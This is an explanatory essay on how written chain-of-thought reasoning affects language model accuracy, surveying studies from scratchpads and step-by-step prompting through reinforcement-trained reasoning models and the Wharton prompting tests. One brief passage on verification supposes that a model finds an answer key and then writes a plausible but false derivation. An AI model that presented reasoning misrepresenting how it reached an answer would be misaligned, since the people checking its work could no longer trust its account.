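# Whether written reasoning steps still help language models that already reason step by step

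## What written reasoning steps are and what they might be good for

A large language model is a program that continues text. When given a question, a well-trained model produces a likely continuation that answers it. On many questions, especially in mathematics and logic, the answer is right more often when the model first writes out intermediate steps. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. In 2022 people had to ask for them, but by late 2026 most models write them unasked because their developers trained them to, and users can't turn them off in several of the strongest models. This has made it hard to tell how much the steps still improve the answers, and whether they help the people who read or have to check them.

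### One token at a time

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words. To produce the next token, the model runs all the text so far through its layers once and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program picks one token, often the one with the highest score, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, notes that long answers are slow because the program cannot select a token until the previous one exists.

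Each pass through the network does a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is, so a problem that needs many operations in a row may not fit into the passes that produce a short answer. But each pass takes as input everything the model has already written, along with the question, so once the model writes down a subtotal, every later pass can use it.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model saw a solved problem about tennis balls before this question. When the solved problem showed only its answer, the model replied 27. When it showed its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

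In the direct version, the number has to come straight after "The answer is", so the network must subtract and add without writing down the 3. In the longer version, one pass does the subtraction and produces the 3, and a later pass uses that 3 to do the addition. By the time the final answer is due, the 9 is already in the text and the model mostly just has to copy it. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. If the model had written 4 instead of 3, the later passes would have used the 4, and the answer would probably have been 10.

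### From scratchpads to a single sentence

The technique began as a way of training models. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models on sums with every carry written out in a space they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training example shows that 9 + 7 leaves a 6 and carries a 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and then gives the answer, 86. Above a certain size, models trained this way could add numbers of up to eight digits, the lengths they had trained on, and had some success with nine and ten digits. Models trained only on sums and answers failed completely on the longer numbers.

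Nye and colleagues also tried scratchpads without any training, by putting a few examples in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it replies. When the four examples in the prompt included the working, the accuracy of a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called weights) at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. They also trained a far smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on the same task. It got 31.8% right when trained to give the result directly and 50.7% when trained to write the working first. Writing out the steps did not always help, though. On real Python programs, with only 374 tasks to learn from, a model that traced each program line by line predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 10% for a model that gave the output directly.

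Instead of training models to write reasoning steps, Wei and colleagues wrote out solutions to eight word problems and put them in the prompt. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried. Models below roughly 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly. On problems that took a single operation to solve, accuracy rose very little or fell.

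Two of their control experiments help explain why the steps improved answers. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. This gave it extra tokens without any reasoning in them, and it did about as well as with no steps at all. In the other, the model gave its answer before its reasoning, which also brought no benefit. This is expected, because the model writes one token at a time and its answer cannot draw on text it has not yet written. The result with dots suggests that the content of the steps matters as well as their length, at least in models that were not trained to use dots.

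*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the worked examples and instead added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question. Once the model had written its steps, a program fed the question and steps back to it with a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in a number. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. With worked examples, the same model reached 93.0% on MultiArith.

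The effect of the added sentence depended a good deal on its exact wording and on the kind of question. On MultiArith, accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think" alone, 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", which was lower than with no added sentence. Asking for steps lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, a set of easier sums, and from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

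### Measuring the gain

All these comparisons measure the gain from written steps as a model's accuracy with steps minus its accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right directly and 65 right with steps, its gain is 25 points. On MultiArith, Kojima's sentence brought a gain of 61 points.

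The gain is a net figure, so in the example the steps might have corrected 30 answers and spoiled 5. Kojima and colleagues found cases where the model reached the correct result, kept writing and then changed to a wrong answer.

The measured gain from written steps also depends on how the researcher obtained the direct answer, so a large gain can reflect a poor baseline rather than good steps. Kojima and colleagues ran their comparison with two different cues for the final answer on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several facts. With a cue fitted to the format of the answer, the model scored 12.7% directly and 54.8% with steps, a gain of 42.1 points. With the plain cue "The answer is", it scored 54.3% directly and 52.3% with steps, a loss of 2 points. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% presumably reflects replies that the scoring program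 could not read as a yes or a no, and much of the apparent gain came from fixing that problem.

### The instruction, the habit and the text

"Does chain of thought help?" can be a question about the instruction in a prompt to reason step by step, the model's tendency to reason that way, or the steps it writes, and the answers can differ.

The step-by-step instruction, whether Kojima's sentence or Wei's worked examples, changes no weights, so it can only elicit reasoning that training has already made possible. Kojima's sentence is the clearest case because it contains no hint of how to do arithmetic, so text-davinci-002 must already have had whatever ability produced the extra correct answers. Wei's small models show the limit of prompting, because worked examples got them to write steps but not good ones.

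Some models write reasoning steps out of habit, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. They learned this habit in training, an explanation that *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considered plausible when ChatGPT showed the same behavior. Developers have since trained models deliberately to write long reasoning before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results). These are called reasoning models. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, gives a range from a few hundred tokens of reasoning to tens of thousands. It also advises customers to state the goal and constraints clearly and not to prescribe every intermediate step, which differs considerably from the advice of 2022.

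Many of these models come with a thinking mode, a setting that switches a separate block of reasoning on or off or adjusts how much of it there is. Together AI's *Reasoning*, the documentation of a company that hosts other developers' models, separates hybrid models, which have such a switch, from models that always reason. At the top of the market the off position is disappearing:

- OpenAI still offers a "none" setting on GPT-6.1 Terra, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists nothing below "low" for that model.
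- Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request to disable thinking, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts one except at its two highest levels of effort.
- Google Cloud gives no way to turn thinking off in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This makes it harder to measure how much written reasoning helps. Researchers can no longer make the obvious comparison by running each of these models with its reasoning on and then off, so they have to get direct answers some other way.

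Written reasoning steps are the text itself, whatever caused the model to write it. The model can take this text as input, a person can read it, and a program can check it. The model can use the steps without a person or program seeing them, so the answer still benefits when customers cannot read them. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of its models. Customers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and they pay for the hidden tokens either way. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers summaries, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement.

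### Accuracy, understanding and verification

Researchers saw early on that written steps might be good for more than correct answers. Wei and colleagues expected steps to let a model use more computation on hard problems, and also to offer "an interpretable window" into its behaviour and a chance to find where its reasoning went wrong. They cautioned that nobody could yet fully describe the computation behind an answer, and that caution still applies. Nye and colleagues read their models' scratchpads to find common errors. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for outside checkers, which have more to verify when the text includes intermediate results.

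Written steps could therefore make answers more accurate, help a person understand a problem or its solution, or let a person or a program verify what the model did. The early experiments show why success at one of these uses is not evidence of success at the others.

Written reasoning steps lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but Kojima and colleagues found many of the steps sensible. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room, that a child's room is in a house, and that the car is therefore in a house. The official answer was the child's room. Although the model's answer didn't match, the steps let a reader see how the model reached it and perhaps agree with it.

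A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read the steps behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found that 48 had sound reasoning and two had reached the right number by coincidence. That is a good record for a 2022 model, but all 50 answers count equally toward an accuracy score, and a student who studied either of the two flawed solutions would have learned incorrect reasoning.

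Steps can also be useful for verification without being useful for understanding, or the reverse. A trace (the full text of a model's steps on one question) of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words long. A program can go through it line by line, but few people will finish it, let alone learn from it. A short, friendly explanation may help a student more and still contain an error the student has no way to find.

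Verifying written reasoning can mean checking whether each step is correct and follows from the ones before, or checking whether the steps report what actually led the model to its answer. A mathematician reading a proof only needs the steps to be correct, however the model found the result. Someone who suspects that a model found the answer key and then wrote a plausible derivation needs to know where the answer came from, which can't be determined by checking the algebra.

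## ChatGPT in 2023: written steps that nobody asked for

In April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues tried the step-by-step prompt on it. A year earlier, the same prompt had sharply raised an older OpenAI model's score on MultiArith. On most arithmetic, it did not improve the results of ChatGPT, which usually wrote out its working anyway. Steps that a model writes without being asked are spontaneous reasoning, and they spoil any experiment that assumes a model writes no steps unless instructed to.

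### Three versions of each question

Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT each question in three ways: alone, followed by a cue for the final answer (which they called "trigger words"), and with an instruction to think step by step. They used the same tasks as Kojima and colleagues: arithmetic and algebra problems, commonsense questions, two symbolic tasks (joining the last letters of names, and following a coin through several flips), and two kinds of puzzle, one about dates and one about shuffled objects.

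On most of the arithmetic tasks, ChatGPT scored highest, or close to it, with the bare question. On the symbolic tasks and the puzzles, the instruction usually still brought a clear improvement, as it had with older models. Chen and colleagues also describe a gain on StrategyQA, but it was only 0.4 points over the bare question.

In the version with trigger words, ChatGPT did clearly better on MultiArith, GSM8K and AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) with the step-by-step prompt than with the cue for an immediate answer. The written steps therefore still helped on these problems, even though the instruction to produce them had become redundant. A researcher who compared only the instruction with the bare question would have measured a gain near zero, and might have concluded that chain of thought had stopped helping with arithmetic.

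One of the unrequested solutions that Chen and colleagues print contains small calculations inside double angle brackets. This notation comes from GSM8K, a set of math problems that *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced at OpenAI. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 and writes `<<4*2=8>>` before the 8, does the same for 12 × 8 = 96, and divides by 16 to get 6 cookies each. When a model trained on these solutions wrote the brackets, a calculator took over the arithmetic, but the brackets were of no use to a ChatGPT user.

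### Whether ChatGPT had memorised the instruction

Chen and colleagues suggested that the cause was instruction tuning, a stage of training in which developers show a model many tasks phrased as instructions, along with good responses. In an early example, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), researchers tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets rewritten in this form. Chen and colleagues proposed that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT on arithmetic problems paired with the step-by-step instruction, and that ChatGPT had memorised the pairing. If so, it would follow the instruction on that kind of problem even when the prompt didn't include it.

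They also suggested that if the instruction adds nothing on some dataset, the developer may have trained the model on that dataset with that instruction. They called this a dataset inference attack and used it to judge that ChatGPT's training had probably included arithmetic and CommonsenseQA with the instruction.

Chen and colleagues directly observed only ChatGPT's scores and replies. They had to infer everything about its training because OpenAI had not published the training data. OpenAI had, however, disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it mixed training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems, into that model's training data. Chen and colleagues thought it highly plausible that ChatGPT had received similar data, and said that their conjectures needed more rigorous tests.

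The angle brackets make it very likely that ChatGPT had seen GSM8K solutions in training. Cobbe and colleagues had put the dataset on the public web, so ChatGPT may have seen it outside instruction tuning. The explanation also assumes a memorised instruction, which isn't needed. In GSM8K, each solution comes right after its problem, with no request to think step by step, and a model that has seen thousands of word problems followed by working will tend to write out working for the next one too.

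Instruction tuning alone can't explain why ChatGPT wrote out steps unasked. Chen and colleagues named it as the feature that set ChatGPT apart from GPT-3, but their GPT-3 figures for MultiArith are the ones that Kojima and colleagues reported for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. That model did much worse without a prompt to reason step by step. The difference more likely lies in what the tuning data contained.

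The dataset inference attack has a similar problem, because the instruction can fail to help for reasons unrelated to training data. It had already failed to help text-davinci-002 on CommonsenseQA and on the easy arithmetic problems in AddSub. Written steps add little when a problem takes only one step.

Later descriptions of training favour the broader account, in which models learn the habit from worked solutions in general. According to *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), developers were by then putting so much step-by-step reasoning into training that ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 used it by default on reasoning problems. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the same explanation for newer instruction-tuned models. A memorised link between an instruction and a few datasets would hardly explain a habit that most models had by 2026.

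### How training produces the habit

The most direct method is to train on worked solutions. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write the full solution, compared with 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. In 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google included worked solutions in the general instruction-tuning data for the Flan models. In *The CoT Collection* (2023), Kim, Joo and colleagues counted only nine tasks with written steps in the Flan Collection and added 1.84 million worked solutions across 1,060 tasks. Training on these solutions raised Flan-T5's accuracy on a set of hard and mostly unfamiliar tasks by 4.34 points for the 3-billion-parameter version and 2.60 points for the 11-billion-parameter version.

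People have to write such solutions or get them from another model. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a way for a model to write most of its own. They showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write steps and an answer for every problem in a training set. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and used the improved model to write the next set of solutions. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

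The loop stalls when the model can't solve any of the remaining training problems, so Zelikman and colleagues added a technique they called rationalization. When GPT-J got a problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer and asked for steps leading to it. Then they removed the hint and trained the model on those steps as though it had found the answer alone.

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt, 60.0% after training on answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large, trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J still scored only 10.7% after STaR, compared with 5.8% after training on answers alone.

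STaR filters solutions by their final answers without checking the steps. On a question with five options, a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time, and the bad reasoning behind those correct guesses goes into the training set. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied solutions made this worse, and that yes-or-no questions were a particular problem. The method also needs a model that already has some reasoning ability. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, failed to improve even on arithmetic.

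Reinforcement learning on checkable answers extends the same idea by training the model on its failures as well as its successes. The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to continue text, and trained it without showing it any worked solutions at this stage. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

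For each question, the model wrote 16 replies. A program rewarded a reply for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. To compare the replies, it subtracted the average reward of the 16 from each reply's reward and divided by the standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 replies are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct reply scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct replies more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 replies earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

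Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Replies also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although they earned no extra reward for length. The model increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* presents this as reasoning that emerged without human demonstrations. That is fair for the length and the checking, but much less so for the basic habit of writing steps, because the researchers prompted the model during training to reason before answering and rewarded it for following that format. Accuracy and length jumped at training step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the limit on reply length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the growth came from the higher limit.

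DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's model for general use, had more training stages than R1-Zero. Because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the developers first trained R1 on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, and later rewarded it for keeping to one language. This reward made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. The developers also found that including worked examples in the prompt, the technique used in 2022, consistently made R1's results worse.

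### Whether the skill was there already

This doesn't show whether training creates the ability to reason in steps or brings out an ability the model already had. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of which contains worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

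In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) tested whether models that had only been pretrained could reason step by step. They gave Google's PaLM-2 Large a question without instructions or examples, then had it continue from each of the ten most likely first tokens instead of only the most likely one.

In one question, a man buys 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. When the model started with its most likely first token, it immediately answered 60 dollars. When it started with a less likely one, it wrote "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses", multiplied 16 by 5 to get 80, subtracted a total discount of 16 on eight glasses and reached the right answer, 64. It was also far more certain of 64. Wang and Zhou measured certainty by how far the probability of each answer token exceeded that of the next most likely token, and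 this gap was 0.994 for 64 and 0.029 for 60.

They turned this into a method by choosing the one of the ten continuations with the most certain answer. On GSM8K, this raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the instruction-tuned version's 67.8%. In this sense, the pretrained model already had most of the ability that instruction tuning added on these problems, but the continuations that showed it were ranked too low to appear.

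Correct paths were easy to find when a problem took one or two steps but scarce when it took three or more. For two coin flips, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%, but for four it rose only from 48% to 55%. Wang and Zhou thought that on artificial tasks like these, worked examples in a prompt did teach the model a procedure.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They had a base model (one with pretraining only) write the solution while the reasoning model made from it ran alongside. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, a classifier identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, such as checking a result. The researchers then pushed the base model towards that kind of step by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity,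 but the base model still had to produce the words and the mathematics.

If this recovers the reasoning model's accuracy, the base model could already carry out the reasoning steps and lacked only the ability to use them at the right time. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems for three reasoning models, each compared with the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
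|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Across all model sizes and three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while imitating a stronger model teaches it new ones.

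I give the first figure more weight than the second. Steering acted on only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning, and random vectors made the base model worse, so the recovery is hard to dismiss. The low figure for the models trained by imitation could mean that they learned new moves, or that the method failed to find the right vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues point out. Even the 76% still relied on the reasoning model to choose every move and when to make it.

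### What would separate the two views

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained model when both get more attempts. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In a 2025 experiment described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yue and colleagues often found that the base model did catch up. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model needed at most 64 attempts to solve each of the 29 problems that training had fixed. Much of the early improvement in that study was in answer format, but a longer run also modestly improved the mathematics, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

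But pass@k is a crude measure. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. A model with a one in 100,000 chance on each attempt has only about a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 1,024 attempts, and it's debatable whether such a model "has" the skill. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes unless someone checks the steps.

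A better test needs known pretraining data and steps that a program can check. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built one with an artificial language in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on simple rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time exceeded that limit.

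Given 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had found valid shortcuts that were absent from its pretraining data, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one move. A comparison model, trained only on its own successful solutions as in STaR, improved faster at first, then stalled and produced many invalid shortcuts.

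This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can build something new, though it did so by combining old rules. The token limit also contributed to the result, since the pretrained model might have solved more of the hard problems with room to write every step. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

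A decisive test of where the habit of writing steps comes from would be to pretrain two models on the same text, but remove the worked solutions for one of them, and then reward both for correct answers without telling either to reason first. If the model pretrained without worked solutions began to write steps, reinforcement learning would have created the habit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero can't serve as that test, because its base model's training text included plenty of worked solutions and its prompt asked for reasoning. Abdulsalam and colleagues came closer on a small scale by varying the pretraining. They found that the shortcuts emerged only when pretraining had already organised the simple rules into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress.

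## Wharton's 2025 test of the instruction to think step by step

If training has already taught a model to write steps, asking for them should add little. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* on eight commercial models, five without built-in reasoning and three with it. Their report is part of a series from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School for people who run businesses, schools and public bodies, many of whom had learned to put "think step by step" in their prompts.

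### 198 questions, 25 times each

The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Meincke and colleagues asked each model every question in three ways. The instruction in the direct version was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." In the step-by-step version, it was only "Think step by step." The default version had neither instruction and did not require a format for the answer. Other wordings of the step-by-step prompt made a negligible difference.

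A model can answer the same question differently each time, because the program running it usually picks tokens partly at random. The researchers therefore ran every question 25 times in each version, for 4,950 replies per model and version. They calculated the average accuracy and counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 trials, in at least 90% of them (23 trials) and in at least 51% (13 trials).

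These measures suit different users. Someone who asks a question once can expect the average score. A company that runs the same check thousands of times may care more about the questions the model never gets wrong. The 51% threshold is close to the result of asking many times and taking the most common answer. An earlier report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), found that the choice of measure greatly affects how capable a model appears.

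### Higher averages, fewer perfect records

The table shows how results changed, in percentage points, when the step-by-step prompt replaced the direct one.

| Model | Built-in reasoning | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 | Fell |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | No | Less than +11.7 | No significant change |
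| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Less than +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 (not significant) | Fell |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest rise in average accuracy, but the number of questions it answered correctly on every attempt fell. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, that number fell by 34, out of 198 questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly improved on both measures.

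The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has five easy questions and five hard ones, and a model answers each 25 times. With the direct prompt, it gets the easy questions right every time and each hard question right 5 times, so 150 of its 250 answers are correct, or 60%. With the step-by-step prompt, it gets each hard question right 13 times but gets three of the easy ones wrong once each. It now has 187 correct answers, or 74.8%. The number of questions it always gets right has fallen from five to two, while the number it gets right more often than not has risen from five to ten.

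Answering correctly in all 25 trials is a very strict standard. A model that gets a question right 99% of the time has a 78% chance of meeting it, and at 97% the chance is only 47%. A large fall in the last column can therefore come from a small loss of reliability on questions the model still usually gets right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the loss was somewhat more serious, since the share of questions it got right at least 90% of the time also fell, by 7.1 points.

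Meincke and colleagues concluded that reasoning steps help with difficult questions but add variability, which causes errors on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly. This is plausible, since the model writes a somewhat different solution each time and any of these may contain a mistake. For the five models without built-in reasoning, step-by-step requests also took 35% to 600% longer than direct ones (5 to 15 extra seconds).

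The gains look smaller when the step-by-step prompt is compared with the default version. Without any instruction, the models usually wrote brief reasoning anyway, as ChatGPT had done with arithmetic in 2023. Meincke and colleagues found that asking these models for steps had little effect. Much of the gain in the table may therefore arise because forbidding the model to reason lowered the baseline score. However, the default version also dropped the required answer format, which alone can shift a score, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for steps.

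### The models that already reason

For the three reasoning models, average accuracy rose or fell by about 3 points. The only other notable change was at the 51% threshold, where o4-mini gained 5.6 points, or 11 questions. Requests with the step-by-step instruction took 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 extra seconds, which is a good reason to leave it out on questions like these.

The test provides very little evidence about whether built-in reasoning itself is useful. Telling a reasoning model to answer without thinking does not switch off its built-in reasoning, and the response times suggest that the models kept reasoning. If the instruction to think step by step added 10 seconds or more, and this was an increase of at most 80%, the direct requests must have taken at least 12 seconds, far longer than a model needs to print the letter of an option. By the same arithmetic, the model with the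 600% increase, which had no built-in reasoning, answered directly in 2.5 seconds or less.

A reasoning model might score 40% if it answered immediately and 75% after its usual reasoning. If it reasoned despite the direct prompt, it would still score 75%, and the step-by-step prompt might raise that to 77%. The experiment would then show a gain of 2 points, even though the model's written reasoning adds at least 35. Even ordinary models don't reliably answer directly when asked to, a problem that researchers examined closely in 2026.

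### Calculation and everything else

GPQA Diamond contains some questions that require calculation and others that depend more on knowledge, and the Wharton figures pool them. Zayne Sprague and colleagues had separated these two kinds of task in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct ones, in 1,218 experiments. Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct prompts and 56.8% with step-by-step prompts.

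They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, checking that the direct prompts produced an answer early in the reply, and found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while there was little or no gain on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

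Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if people agree on a formal system for solving it, as they do for multiplying 12 by 4. One CommonsenseQA question asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. That problem isn't symbolic, because no standard calculation leads to the answer, "waterfall".

To find out why steps help with symbolic problems, they separated making a plan from carrying it out. A model first wrote its plan for a word problem as a short Python program. It then either stated the result at once or worked through the program in writing. In a third version, a Python interpreter ran the program. Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing rather than from having one, and the interpreter usually did even better. On this evidence, steps help mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results, which a calculator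 or an interpreter does more reliably.

Reasoning steps significantly helped 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, even though its questions need little calculation. The researchers also noted that a reply with steps uses more computation than a direct one, so a fair comparison would give the direct method equal computation, for example by combining several attempts. That would probably shrink the gains. Their 2024 results cover ordinary models prompted to write steps, so they don't show how trained reasoning affects later models.

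### Tasks where steps do harm

Written steps lower accuracy on some tasks, a few of which can be predicted from psychology. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks that people do worse on when they put their thinking into words, then tested models on them with and without a step-by-step prompt.

The clearest result came from artificial grammars. An artificial grammar is like a map with a few junctions where each road adds a letter, so every route spells a "word". People who have seen enough of these words can often tell a new valid word from a fake without being able to say how. In some studies, but not all, they did worse when told to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues built 100 grammars and 4,400 problems. In each problem, a model saw 15 valid words and had to judge whether another word was valid. Half of the words to judge were fakes made by changing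 one letter of a valid word, so guessing would score 50%.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% when it answered directly to 64.4% when it reasoned step by step, which removed more than half of its advantage over guessing. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7% and Llama 3.1 70B from 65.9% to 57.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy didn't change significantly. The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is weaker evidence because it compares two different models. GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers on a subset of the problems, while OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers couldn't turn off, scored 57.7% on the same subset.

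Written steps also worsened results on two other tasks. In one, a model saw a face and had to find the same person among several pictures of people who all fitted the same description. All six models that could read images did worse with steps. In the other, models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, and steps increased the number of rounds they needed by up to 331%. Liu and colleagues suggest that words capture fine visual differences and irregular patterns poorly, and that writing pushes a model towards simple rules that miss them.

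On the remaining three tasks, models did not share the human weakness. Steps generally helped them notice logical contradictions, perhaps because the models had seen far more formal logic than the people in the original experiments. Steps also helped them weigh long lists of features, which overload human memory, but made little difference to a problem about tilting glasses of water. Comparing models with people is useful for finding tasks where steps may hurt, but it correctly predicted the results for only three of these six tasks.

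More recent studies have found similar harm when reasoning comes from the model's own settings and training. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the letters of a text. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 out of 1 with its thinking mode off and 0.819 with it on. Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored 99.8% at finding the longest string in a list when given four examples, so reasoning doesn't rule out high scores on such tasks.

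*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend. The models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. The longer reasoning probably caused some of these failures, because limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced them. Part of the pattern could also be due to hard questions taking longer.

Losing a learned pattern is sometimes desirable. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) started from the idea that tests of implicit bias, like artificial grammars, might depend on learned statistical patterns. Reasoning reduced the measured bias, but only selectively, and the experiments showed important limits to the parallel with artificial grammars.

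### Worked examples for reasoning models

The strongest evidence against Wharton's result comes from *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), published three months earlier. Ge, Liu and colleagues tested seven open reasoning models on six sets of mathematics problems. They gave the models each problem alone, with Kojima's sentence, or with five worked examples. The sentence or the examples improved accuracy in 72% of the comparisons.

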